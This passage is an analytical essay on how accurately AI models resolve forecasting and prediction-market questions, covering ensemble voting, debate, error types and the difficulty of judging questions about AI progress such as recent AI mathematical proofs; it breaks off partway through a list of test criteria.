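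Kota's simple majority reached only 82.93%. The calculation fails because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. Kota measures this with a correlation, which is 0 if one model's mistakes give no information about another's and 1 if two models get exactly the same questions wrong. It was 0.53 for OpenAI's model and Llama, 0.58 for OpenAI's model and DeepSeek, and 0.69 for DeepSeek and Llama. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions but on 77% of those that DeepSeek got wrong.

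Kota's figures imply that all three models were wrong on about 114 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on about seven. Voting can't correct errors that all three models share, so even a referee who always picked the right answer when the models disagreed would have raised the accuracy only to about 90%.

The gains from voting were small. The published overlaps imply that DeepSeek and the simple majority gave different answers on about 44 questions and that the majority was right on about 25 of them, a net gain of about six. Weighting the votes by confidence gained another six, for a total lead of 12 questions out of 1,189 over DeepSeek alone. Kota calls the improvement statistically significant but reports no test against the best single model, and a lead of that size could well be luck. Disagreement between the models is more useful as a warning that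 an answer may be wrong, since the majority was right on only 58% of the questions where they split.

Some of the correlation comes from Kota's design. All three models read the same extracts, so if the extracts lacked the answer, all three were likely to fail. Models that searched separately might make more varied mistakes. But Chainlink notes that language models increasingly share training data and may share biases as a result, and doubts that consensus is enough to remove them.

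FutureSearch's system offers a little evidence that varying the prompts and models helps. The Gemini agent with its own prompt disagreed with each of the other two on 100 or more questions, while those two disagreed with each other on only 70. Opus 4.5, a different model, made all of the system's annulments, including a correct one for one of the three questions in the expert's sample that needed annulling. Bosse and colleagues don't report how often Opus was right when it overrode the majority of the Gemini agents, so the overall benefit is unknown.

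Debate is another way to combine models, but Kota's debating system scored 76.11%, worse than any of the three models alone in the voting experiment. Kota attributes this to "persuasive error propagation", in which a confident but wrong argument leads another model to abandon a correct answer. Kota contrasts this result with earlier work by Du and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from about 70% to 95%. A model often can't check an interpretation of incomplete evidence the way it can check each step of a calculation.

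Kota's numbers don't support that explanation for the drop, though it is plausible. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 individual answers after reading each other's arguments, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. The debating system got about 80 fewer questions right than the simple majority, so the debate can't account for most of the difference.

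Undoing those changes shows that each model was right only about 75% or 76% of the time before the debate began, compared with 81% or 82% in the voting experiment. Kota says that the first round of the debate followed the same process as the voting experiment. The printed debate prompt differs slightly, with an instruction to rely only on the evidence provided, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of six percentage points. Whatever the reason, the models were less accurate before they exchanged any arguments, so the experiment suggests that debate made little difference in either direction. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites other research in which debate may have reduced accuracy, and calls it an open question how best to combine models' answers in a real oracle.

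### What wrong verdicts do to forecasters' scores

A 5% error rate may sound tolerable, but it has a large effect on the scores of good forecasters. Suppose an event happens and a forecaster gave it a probability p. If the resolver records the wrong outcome with probability e, the forecaster's expected Brier score is

(1 − e)(1 − p)² + e·p²

If the resolver makes no errors, a 95% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score (squared error) of 0.0025. If the resolver flips 5% of verdicts, the expected score is 0.0475, nineteen times as high.

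| Forecast for an event that happens | Score with correct verdicts | Expected score with 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 80% | 0.0400 | 0.0700 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0491 |

The increase is e(2p − 1), so confident forecasters lose the most and somebody who says 50% loses nothing. The ranking can also change. The forecaster who said 99% was closer to the truth than the one who said 95%, but now has the worse expected score. A forecaster who knows about the errors does best by avoiding extreme probabilities, which means partly forecasting the resolver's verdict. Logarithmic scores, such as the one Metaculus uses in its tournaments, penalize a confident forecast even more when the verdict is wrong.

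Those figures assume that errors are random, but errors in one direction can do more damage. For example, a resolver might accept companies' announcements too readily when judging 100 questions about whether AI systems will reach certain benchmark scores by a deadline. If 20 should resolve YES and it wrongly resolves eight others YES, its error rate is 8%, which is within the interval for FutureSearch's system. A forecaster who gives every question 20% should get a better Brier score than one who gives every question 28%, by 0.160 to 0.166 (lower is better). With the resolver's verdicts, the second forecaster wins by 0.202 to 0.208. Anyone who used the verdicts to measure AI progress would also count 40% too many successes.

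Researchers who use a model resolver to compare forecasting methods face the same risk. Bosse and colleagues found that splitting questions into smaller ones improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 on a sample of 500 questions. At their estimated error rate, about 25 of the 500 verdicts are wrong. Random errors would affect both methods about equally, but errors that favoured one method could account for part of such a small gap. When they redrew the sample 10,000 times, splitting questions scored better in 94.4% of the draws. Redrawing shows how much the result depends on which questions were in the sample, but it can't detect wrong verdicts because every draw reuses the same verdicts.

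### Few of the tested questions are about AI

None of these tests reports an accuracy for questions about AI. The closest categories in Kota's results are "science and technology" and "companies", and both have low scores. The confidence-weighted vote was right on six of the ten science and technology questions, but with so few questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. It was right on 58% of the 50 company questions, with a plausible range of about 44% to 71%. By comparison, it scored 92.9% on sports and 91.3% on elections.

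The result on company questions may be no better than giving the same answer every time. Always answering YES would have been right for 60% of the company questions in Nel's smaller sample from the same benchmark, though Kota's sample may have had a different balance. Kota also doesn't say how many questions in either category were about AI, and a question about a company going public may have little in common with one about an AI benchmark.

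FutureSearch's set probably includes some questions that touch on AI, because 500 of the 2,500 texts used to inspire them were about companies in the S&P 500 index. But Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into twelve subject groups, and none was about AI. They acknowledge that drawing on news favours current affairs over science and technology, and suggest AI development as a subject for future question sets. Chainlink reports three categories, sports, cryptocurrency and politics, which are also the three largest among the disputed markets that Wen and colleagues collected.

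The newest models in these tests are Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, and no one seems to have published a test of a resolver built on a model from the second half of 2026. Current models are better at searching and at following long instructions, so they would probably beat these scores on the same questions. It is harder to guess how much they would improve on questions about AI, since a better model can't make up for missing evidence or vague criteria.

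An expert could measure a resolver's error rate on questions about AI directly with fairly little work. If the true rate were 5%, they could estimate it to within about three percentage points by checking 200 of the resolver's verdicts by hand. At FutureSearch's 13 minutes per question, this would take about 43 hours.

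## When a model and a human resolver disagree, what is the disagreement about?

The published cases fall into five kinds: the model missed evidence, misread dates, took a lack of reports as proof that nothing had happened, gave a verdict where a human would have annulled the question, or read the criteria differently from the human. The remedy depends on the kind of mistake, which an error rate doesn't show. A better search engine would help a model that missed a web page, but not one that read the criteria differently.

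Kota classifies errors differently, by cause: retrieval failure, temporal reasoning error, hallucination, shared bias and persuasive error propagation. Kota doesn't count how often each type occurs, and none of the examples in the thesis is about AI.

### Missed evidence

One of Kota's questions was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources the software retrieved mentioned it. They listed other confirmed hosts, so all three models answered NO. Kota uses this as an example of a retrieval failure, which is hard to spot from the verdict because the models cited real sources and reasoned sensibly from them.

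Kota illustrates hallucination, where a model makes a claim that its evidence doesn't support, with a question about whether the word "Star" would appear in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album. The correct answer was YES. Two models reported that the word wasn't there, although their sources covered the lyrics at length. Kota's software gave the models extracts rather than full pages, so the relevant line may have been missing, which would make this partly another retrieval failure. The third model interpreted "Star" as a performer and answered NO with 0.75 confidence, even though the criteria explained how to match words in lyrics.

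### Misread dates

Kota's example of a temporal reasoning error is the S&P 500 question, on which three models treated old forecasts as grounds for a NO. On the road-safety grants question, Gemini 3 Pro made a different mistake about dates by trusting a "last updated" stamp, which Opus 4.5 did not do. The stamp showed that somebody had edited the page during the period, but not what they had changed, which could have been as minor as a phone number.

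A benchmark leaderboard could cause the same problem if it lists each AI model's release date but not when the organisers posted its score.

### Silence taken as a NO

OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, keeps a list of people and organisations that Americans may not do business with. One FutureSearch question asked whether, in the last eleven weeks of 2025, OFAC would add at least five Venezuela-related names under either of two executive orders. The reliable way to answer is to search the list's interactive database. The Gemini agents found no reports of such additions, took that as proof of NO, and got the question wrong.

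Bosse and colleagues point out that silence is sometimes good evidence. If the US had attacked Greenland, everyone would have heard. The inference fails for obscure events, such as the publication of a tender for an undersea cable extension. Let p be the chance that the event happened, before anyone searches, and r the chance that a search would find it if it had. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that it happened anyway is

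p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

About 30% of FutureSearch's questions resolved YES, so we can set p at 0.3. If a search would find the event 99% of the time, an empty search leaves a 0.4% chance that it happened. If a search would find it only half the time, that chance is 18%, which is far too high for a confident NO. A search is more likely to miss a new score on a little-known benchmark, which is closer to the sanctions list, than an AI proof of a famous conjecture, which is closer to the Greenland case.

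Kota's example of shared bias also seems to belong here. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. According to the sources, the cuts were about $625 billion in the House bill and over $200 billion more in the Senate's. All three models identified the Senate version as exceeding the threshold, but they answered NO because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. The official answer was YES. The models treated missing evidence of enactment as a NO, although Kota describes the error as misreading evidence that was present.

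All three models answered NO on the Powell, S&P 500, Swift and Medicaid questions, where the official answer was YES. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a general tendency, but a resolver that leaned toward NO would make AI progress look slower than it was.

Persuasive error propagation, the remaining type on Kota's list, can occur only when models debate. After reading the others' arguments, OpenAI's model changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and 16 wrong answers to right ones. DeepSeek did better, changing 3 right answers to wrong ones and 9 wrong answers to right ones. Kota suggests that OpenAI's model did worse because its errors overlapped least with the others', so it more often abandoned a correct minority view. Either model's split could be due to chance.

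### Verdicts where a human would annul

FutureSearch's expert annulled 3 of 100 questions. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the whole set, or about 58 questions, needed annulling, and the low end of their range is 16. The full system annulled only five, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

Models also seem to miss ambiguity when they screen questions. FutureSearch kept only questions that a model had rated "great" for being unambiguous, but outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of them judged 12 to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

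Two of the expert's annulments concerned figures that the permitted sources had never published. A model might find such a figure elsewhere and give a factually correct answer. The human would still be right to annul the question, because forecasters had relied on criteria that excluded that source. On a question about AI, this could happen if the criteria required a score from an independent tester who never ran the test, while the developer published its own score.

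*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a similar problem in court. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute over a trampoline. The paper points out that this assumes there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. It says critics have mostly attacked the second assumption. Requiring a resolver to answer only YES or NO also assumes that there is one correct answer.

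### Two readings of the same rule

In 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, the market would resolve YES if someone photographed or filmed him "wearing a suit" between May 22 and June 30. On June 24 he attended a NATO summit in a jacket and trousers that seemed to match in fabric, though the cut was less traditional than a classic Western suit's. The BBC reported that he had swapped military fatigues for a "black suit".

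The market first resolved YES, then somebody disputed it. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* recounts that UMA had ruled in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. One trader argued that the press coverage was more than enough to establish a consensus of credible reporting. But UMA's token holders voted 93.25% for "No Suit" and 5.44% for "Yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The market, which had drawn $242 million in trades, resolved NO on July 8.

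The dispute was about what the word "suit" means, so reading the rule literally doesn't settle it. One side relied on how journalists used the word and the other on how UMA had ruled before. A model that searched the news would probably have answered YES, while one whose sources included the May ruling might have answered NO.

The market on the end of the 2025 US government shutdown was different because its wording was clear. Its rule, which Struct reproduces in full, named the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) status page as the source and specified that the date of OPM's announcement would count even if the announcement gave a later date for reopening. The market therefore resolved to November 13, when the page changed, rather than the evening before, when the president signed the funding bill.

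*End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* (Squiffs and Capozzalo, 2025) reports that the market's implied probability for November 12 fell from 97% before the signing to 72% by 11 pm and 1% after midnight. Polymarket had put up a large blue banner telling traders to read the rules.

The argument for following the question's evident intent is that people thought they were betting on when the shutdown would end, and it ended on the 12th. The website's delay gave no information about politics. In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, Hall describes people who gave up on prediction markets after a result that "seemed to contradict the spirit of their bet".

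The argument for following the literal wording is that anyone could read it in advance. As the price fell that evening, some traders were presumably betting against November 12 because they had read the rule and checked the page. Paying out on the 12th would have cost them money for being careful. A resolver that follows intent also has to decide what everyone meant, and people on opposite sides of a bet have an incentive to remember that differently.

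Traders can fairly expect a literal resolver to reach a verdict they could have worked out from the text, even if it is a silly one. They shouldn't expect the market price under such a resolver to be a good forecast of the event in the title. A resolver that follows intent should protect them from technicalities, but its greater discretion makes the ruling more uncertain. The literal approach seems fairer when money is at stake and the text is clear.

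The literal answer is less satisfactory when a question is meant to help people learn about AI. On the imaginary MathTest question, the literal answer is NO because the organisers posted the 91% score two days after the deadline. YES would be more useful to a reader who wants to know what AI could do by June 30.

Sometimes the rules allow two conflicting standards. After Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Polymarket traders disagreed about whether official information or a consensus of credible reporting should decide the outcome. A question about AI could raise the same problem if a company announced a result that outside experts doubted.

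### Which way do models lean?

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tests how people and models weigh a rule's wording against its purpose. One of the rules bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand-new shoes violates the wording but not the purpose, and a visitor with filthy bare feet does the opposite. People and models considered both wording and purpose, and generally gave more weight to the wording. This held for new scenarios that the first group of models couldn't have seen in training.

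However, the models differed a lot on the hard cases. When somebody had broken only the letter of a rule, Claude 3 Opus judged the rule broken in 89% to 98% of its answers, and Gemini Pro 1.5 in 54% to 70%. When somebody had violated only the rule's purpose, Claude judged it broken in 18% to 24% of its answers, and Gemini in 46% to 49%. The choice of model could therefore decide the outcome of a question like the shutdown one.

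Each range covers two versions of the prompt, one telling the model that it had four seconds to answer and the other that it must reflect for fifteen. Neither version affected how much computation the model did, but the wording still changed some answers. People given more time relied more on the text and less on the purpose. When Nunes and colleagues had models reason more before answering, most showed no detectable change, but GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 relied more on the purpose. Prompting for a literal reading might override such leanings, but this experiment didn't test that.

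### How much the wording of the prompt matters

Older models could change their decisions when a question was reworded. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and asked each model whether the policy covered the loss. They worded the question in nine ways that should all lead to the same decision, for example by reversing "yes or no" or asking whether the customer was *not* covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same decision under all nine wordings.

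That figure makes the models look worse than they would be in practice, because some of the wordings confused even people, and many of the models were small. GPT-4, the strongest of them, gave the same decision under at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of the 138 scenarios. But even one wording in nine that changes the decision is a problem if the person who writes the prompt has a bet on the outcome.

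Models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used real court cases to build 500 questions about which party should win. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes picked different winners on different runs, even with the randomness setting at zero.

Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, which found that a newer model, GPT-5, was fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering. Its judgments still didn't match people's well, so a model can be consistent without reading a rule as ordinary people would. These tests used insurance policies and court cases, and forecasting criteria are usually more specific. But words such as "solve", "autonomously" or "state of the art" in a question about AI would leave about as much room for interpretation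 as "landscaping".

### Human resolvers disagree with each other too

During another artist's halftime show at the 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone. Polymarket and Kalshi both had markets on whether she would perform. The law firm Steptoe reports that Polymarket resolved its market YES. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing, but it wasn't clear whether she had sung, so Kalshi settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO. The outcomes differed at least partly because the rulebooks did. A model that answered YES would be marked correct in a test that used Polymarket's verdict as the right answer, but not in one based on Kalshi's settlement, which was neither YES nor NO.

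*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives a better idea of where people disagree. Three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. All 29 agreed closely where the regulations prescribed how to mark. But the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings when the regulations left the quality of the reasoning to their judgment, and 22 of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range.

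When three examiners split two to one, a model that follows the majority agrees with two of the three examiners, while only one of the three possible pairs of examiners agrees. The model therefore seems more reliable than the humans, though nothing shows that the majority's reading is right. Anyone who chooses a model for its agreement with a human panel will tend to get the majority's reading, and the minority's will disappear from the results.

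Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared 26 models with 500 people on matters such as how long a building project can reasonably overrun. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less, and models sometimes treated a matter of judgment as a fixed rule. So when several models agree on a vague criterion, they may agree because they share a habit, and a group of people might well have disagreed.

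The official verdict is final for payouts, even if it is wrong. Tim Craig of DL News reports that a $7 million Polymarket bet on a mineral deal between Ukraine and the US resolved YES in March 2025, although the two countries had no official agreement. A model that answered NO would have counted as wrong in any test against Polymarket's verdicts. Most published accuracy figures for model resolvers measure agreement with official verdicts like this one. FutureSearch's expert provides a more independent standard, but it is still one person's reading of the criteria.

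A fairer test would have two or more people resolve the same questions without seeing each other's verdicts or the model's. How often they disagreed would show how much disagreement to expect from a competent resolver, human or not. Researchers don't seem to have published such a figure for forecasting questions, about AI or anything else.

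## Why are questions about AI progress harder to judge than most?

Most forecasting questions are about events that an independent body records, such as an electoral commission that counts votes or a statistics office that publishes the unemployment rate. AI has few such record-keepers. Often only the company that built a system knows what the system did, and the company may not have released it for anyone else to test. A question's criteria may also depend on words such as "autonomously" or "general", which experts use differently.

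Benchmark scores don't always mean the same thing. Metaculus asked its users to forecast the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on August 31, 2026. The index combines several tests, and the company behind it replaces some of them as they become too easy for models. A model's score can therefore drop even though the model hasn't changed, and if the criteria don't name a version of the index, the resolver has to pick one. Organisers also tend to retire a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right, which is about when a question about a very high score needs to be resolved.

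Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with Claude. A resolver that finds the August article and doesn't check its date will answer NO, and a model trained before November may have no training data that contradicts the article.

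### What OpenAI proved

In September 2026, an AI system settled a problem that several existing forecasting questions covered or seemed to cover. The problem was whether a smooth flow always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a non-profit foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each.

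OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that it doesn't. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found a proof in 88 hours. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Clay's official description of the problem is by the mathematician Charles Fefferman. As Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, sets it out, the fluid obeys

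∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force such as gravity. The condition div u = 0 means that the fluid can't be compressed. To solve the problem, somebody has to prove any one of four statements:

- A: With no outside force (f = 0), every smooth starting flow in infinite space leads to a solution that stays smooth forever and has finite energy.
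- B: The same is true of flows that repeat periodically through space.
- C: In infinite space, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no such solution exists.
- D: There is also a periodic example of this kind.

OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its construction, the fluid starts at rest. The force is smooth at all times, including the moment of breakdown, and is zero outside a bounded region. The fluid's energy stays finite while its top speed grows without limit. No solution with that start and force can stay smooth forever, which proves C.

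Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but somebody still has to check that this statement matches Clay's. Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, a market on an unrelated attempt in December 2025, listed such a mismatch as one way the attempt could fail.

### Was it the wrong problem?

Clay's Navier–Stokes prize can be won by proving any one of four statements, a choice that Fefferman says is meant to give "reasonable leeway to solvers". Statements A and B set the force f to zero, but C and D explicitly allow a force. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), an answer in either direction can win. Yet Park (2026), in *OpenAI's 10,000-Agent Navier-Stokes Claim Solves the Wrong Problem*, reported that the prize is for the "unforced" equations and that OpenAI's result therefore doesn't qualify.

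The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* was more cautious. It left open whether a breakdown under an outside force satisfies the Clay Mathematics Institute's formulation of the problem, but took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. That is weak evidence, because the institute doesn't accept direct submissions, according to its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*. The article also mixed up two results on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI's agents had solved the version without a force, while Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved the version with one.

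A model resolver could easily repeat these mistakes. Park's headline seems to answer the resolver's question directly, and it would appear in any list of search results. Fefferman's PDF is full of formulas, predates the proof and never mentions OpenAI. FutureSearch's main model already tended to trust search snippets, so it might not have opened the PDF at all. (The news site describes Park as a "Forkast mind", which may mean that an AI wrote the article. If so, a model resolver could end up relying on another model's error.)

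Checking the label on Clay's website wouldn't have been enough either. The Clay Mathematics Institute still labeled the problem "Unsolved" on its *Navier-Stokes Equation* page on September 10. The next day, its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled". By late November the label was "Active", according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. MathWorld's own table lists the Riemann hypothesis as "solved" but Navier–Stokes as having only a "proposed solution", although both proofs have passed a check in Lean.

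A rule that refers to the Millennium Prize Problem refers to Clay's text, so a resolver applying it should accept that OpenAI's proof settles the problem. Scientific American wrote that the Clay problem "as written, is solved", but that many experts imagine it without the force. The critics do have a reasonable point about the spirit of the problem, because OpenAI's method depends on the force and it isn't clear that anyone can extend it to work without one. Some mathematicians may therefore see the result as a loophole.

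### Why none of four existing rules gives a YES yet

Four questions from before the proof show how much depends on the wording. One is Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* Kalshi has a market on the next Millennium Prize, with rules that appear in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* The third is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which is due to run until 2070. The last is Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?*

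| Question | What has to happen | Limits on human help | Forecast before the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, Millennium problem | A peer-reviewed paper or an "officially accepted CMI submission" | People may prompt the model but add no mathematical insight | 31% (July 2025) |
| Kalshi, on Solflare | Clay announces an award | None | 3% before 2027, 38% before 2030 (June 2026) |
| Metaculus | A mathematics journal publishes the proof or disproof after peer review | The AI must be "operating independently" | Median of December 2035 (June 2026) |
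| Manifold, 129 conjectures | Most mathematicians accept a proof of a listed conjecture | The AI must do over 90% of the work, and no human may have solved it first | 29% before 2027 (April 2026) |

As of December 5, 2026, the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't satisfy any of these rules. No journal appears to have published it, so the Metaculus question and Manifold's question about the Millennium problems should both stay open. Manifold's question also allows an "officially accepted CMI submission", but Clay takes no submissions, so the nearest equivalent would be a prize.

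Manifold's rule also requires the paper to demonstrate that an AI generated the proof. Referees check whether a proof is correct, but they don't normally investigate who or what produced it. A qualifying proof must become publicly available before 2030, but it's unclear whether the version that OpenAI posted in 2026 would count if a journal published the proof in 2031. A related market by the same author, Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, dates the event from the first public preprint, which suggests YES, but the rule for the 2030 market doesn't mention preprints.

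Kalshi's rule has the clearest source and the longest delay. On December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced no award in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) and defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. Clay requires that a solution be published in a suitable outlet at least two years before an award and that mathematicians generally accept it. Even if Clay treated OpenAI's posting as publication, which its normal conditions wouldn't allow, the earliest possible award date would be September 2028. Clay announced its last award, for the Poincaré conjecture, in 2010, after Grigori Perelman had posted a proof in 2002 and 2003.

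In June 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a 13% chance of an award before 2028, although Clay's rules would have required a solution published by the end of 2025 and there wasn't one. Some traders were probably forecasting when somebody would solve a problem rather than when Clay would pay, though Clay can change its rules, and a thinly traded price can simply be wrong.

Even an award might not clearly settle the Kalshi market. Its rule excludes "a counterexample or disproof" unless the market specifically includes counterexamples, and OpenAI describes C and D as the versions that amount to a disproof. But C is also one of the four statements that Clay asks people to prove, so a proof of C is a "positive proof as originally stated", which the rule requires. YES seems the better reading if Clay awards the prize, since the market's title is about awards. A model that applies the exclusion literally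 could still answer NO and quote the rule in support.

It is also unclear who would receive the prize. Clay can include people whose earlier work a solution depends on. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, imagined the money going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme led to the result, because Clay can't give it to an AI. Kalshi's market would then resolve YES, but a resolver for Manifold's question might see headlines about two human winners and conclude that no AI had solved the problem.

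The 129-conjectures market is different because Navier–Stokes isn't on its list. The list comes from a Wikipedia article as it stood on August 1, 2025, and the market's creator copied all the names into a comment. A resolver told only that AI had solved a very famous problem would get this wrong. But the list does include the Riemann hypothesis and the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem that AI solved in July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The market could therefore resolve YES for 2027 and all later years without Navier–Stokes if the creator decides that AI did over 90% of the work on either problem.

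If Navier–Stokes had been on the list, the argument about the outside force would have mattered more. In March 2026, the creator added that if a problem has several versions, the AI must prove the strongest. A breakdown without an outside force would be a stronger result than the one OpenAI's system proved.

### How much of the work was the AI's?

Manifold, Metaculus and the creator of the 129-conjectures market all limit human help, but their limits differ. OpenAI's staff intervened several times while the agents were running. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved the unforced Euler problem, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful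 ideas from each group and share them with the others.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as both "autonomous" and "under their direction" in the same sentence. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says mathematicians and AI models produced the proof together, and notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this.

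On OpenAI's account, the proof probably passes Manifold's test for the Millennium problems, which allows prompting, and OpenAI says the ideas it passed around came from the agents. The Metaculus question's phrase "operating independently" is harder to satisfy when people redirect the work as it happens. The other Manifold market sets a 90% threshold without specifying what to measure. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes, so by volume they did nearly all the work. But the decision to concentrate on that problem after the Euler result may have contributed more to the proof than most of those messages.

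Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Anyone can run the Lean check, but nobody outside the company can repeat the search, because the model was unreleased and still in training, and OpenAI switched the agents to a newer version partway through. Repeating the search would also be expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the original cost millions of dollars.

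A dispute over credit makes the AI's share of the work even harder to judge. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems with Claude and Codex for almost a year when they made a breakthrough on August 15. OpenAI says it began work on September 1, after hearing a rumour that it later connected to the pair. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, and reports getting no answer on that point. Buckmaster was not making an accusation, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

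OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thinks de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly, and recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force.

This matters for the resolution because Manifold's rule for the Millennium problems limits human help with data to "curating publicly available training data". If unpublished drafts were in the training data, a strict reader could say the proof fails the autonomy test, even though nobody at OpenAI supplied a mathematical idea. As The Next Web notes, outsiders can't inspect the training process to find out. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of its prompts, which a resolver would also need, but the prompts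 wouldn't show what was in the training data.

The dispute doesn't show that humans solved the problem first, since the pair's finished result was about the Euler equations. But the order of events still matters, and press coverage of it is unreliable. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI deployed the agents on August 28, which would be before OpenAI says it heard the rumour. But OpenAI says it began training the model on that date. Its agents finished on September 5 after running for 88 hours, which puts their start on September 1. A resolver that relied on Semafor's date could wrongly rule that the rumour played no part.

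### Yang–Mills, where half the problem is still open

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced another AI proof about a Millennium Prize Problem, this time on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces that act inside atomic nuclei. Solving the problem requires both constructing a quantum version of the theory rigorously in four dimensions and proving that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's system did the construction. A group led by the physicist David Gross examined the Lean version of the proof and confirmed in November that the construction meets a standard set of requirements, the Wightman axioms. The mass gap is still open, and MathWorld lists the problem as unsolved.

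The headlines about the two proofs look alike, but solving the Navier–Stokes problem requires proving only one of four statements, while solving the Yang–Mills problem requires proving both of its parts. The Yang–Mills proof covers only one part, so it would fail all four rules even if a journal published it. Manifold's Millennium rule requires a proof that "fully resolves" a problem, Kalshi's excludes partial solutions, and the Metaculus question requires the AI to solve the problem. Yang–Mills isn't among the 129 conjectures, and even if it were, the creator's rule about problems with several parts would exclude this proof.

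### The question about "weakly general AI"

The word "general" is harder to judge than "autonomously" because people disagree about what a general AI would be able to do. Metaculus has tried to avoid this problem by using specific tests to define a "weakly general" AI. About 1,700 people have forecast when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce one. In June 2026, their median forecast was June 23, 2028, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from November 2026 to March 2032.

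The question dates from 2020 and requires "a single unified software system" that can pass four tests:

- **Conversation.** It must reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges chat by text with people and programs and try to tell which is which. The standard is the one for the Silver Prize in the Loebner competition.
- **Pronouns.** It must score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a word such as "it" refers to.
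- **School mathematics.** It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
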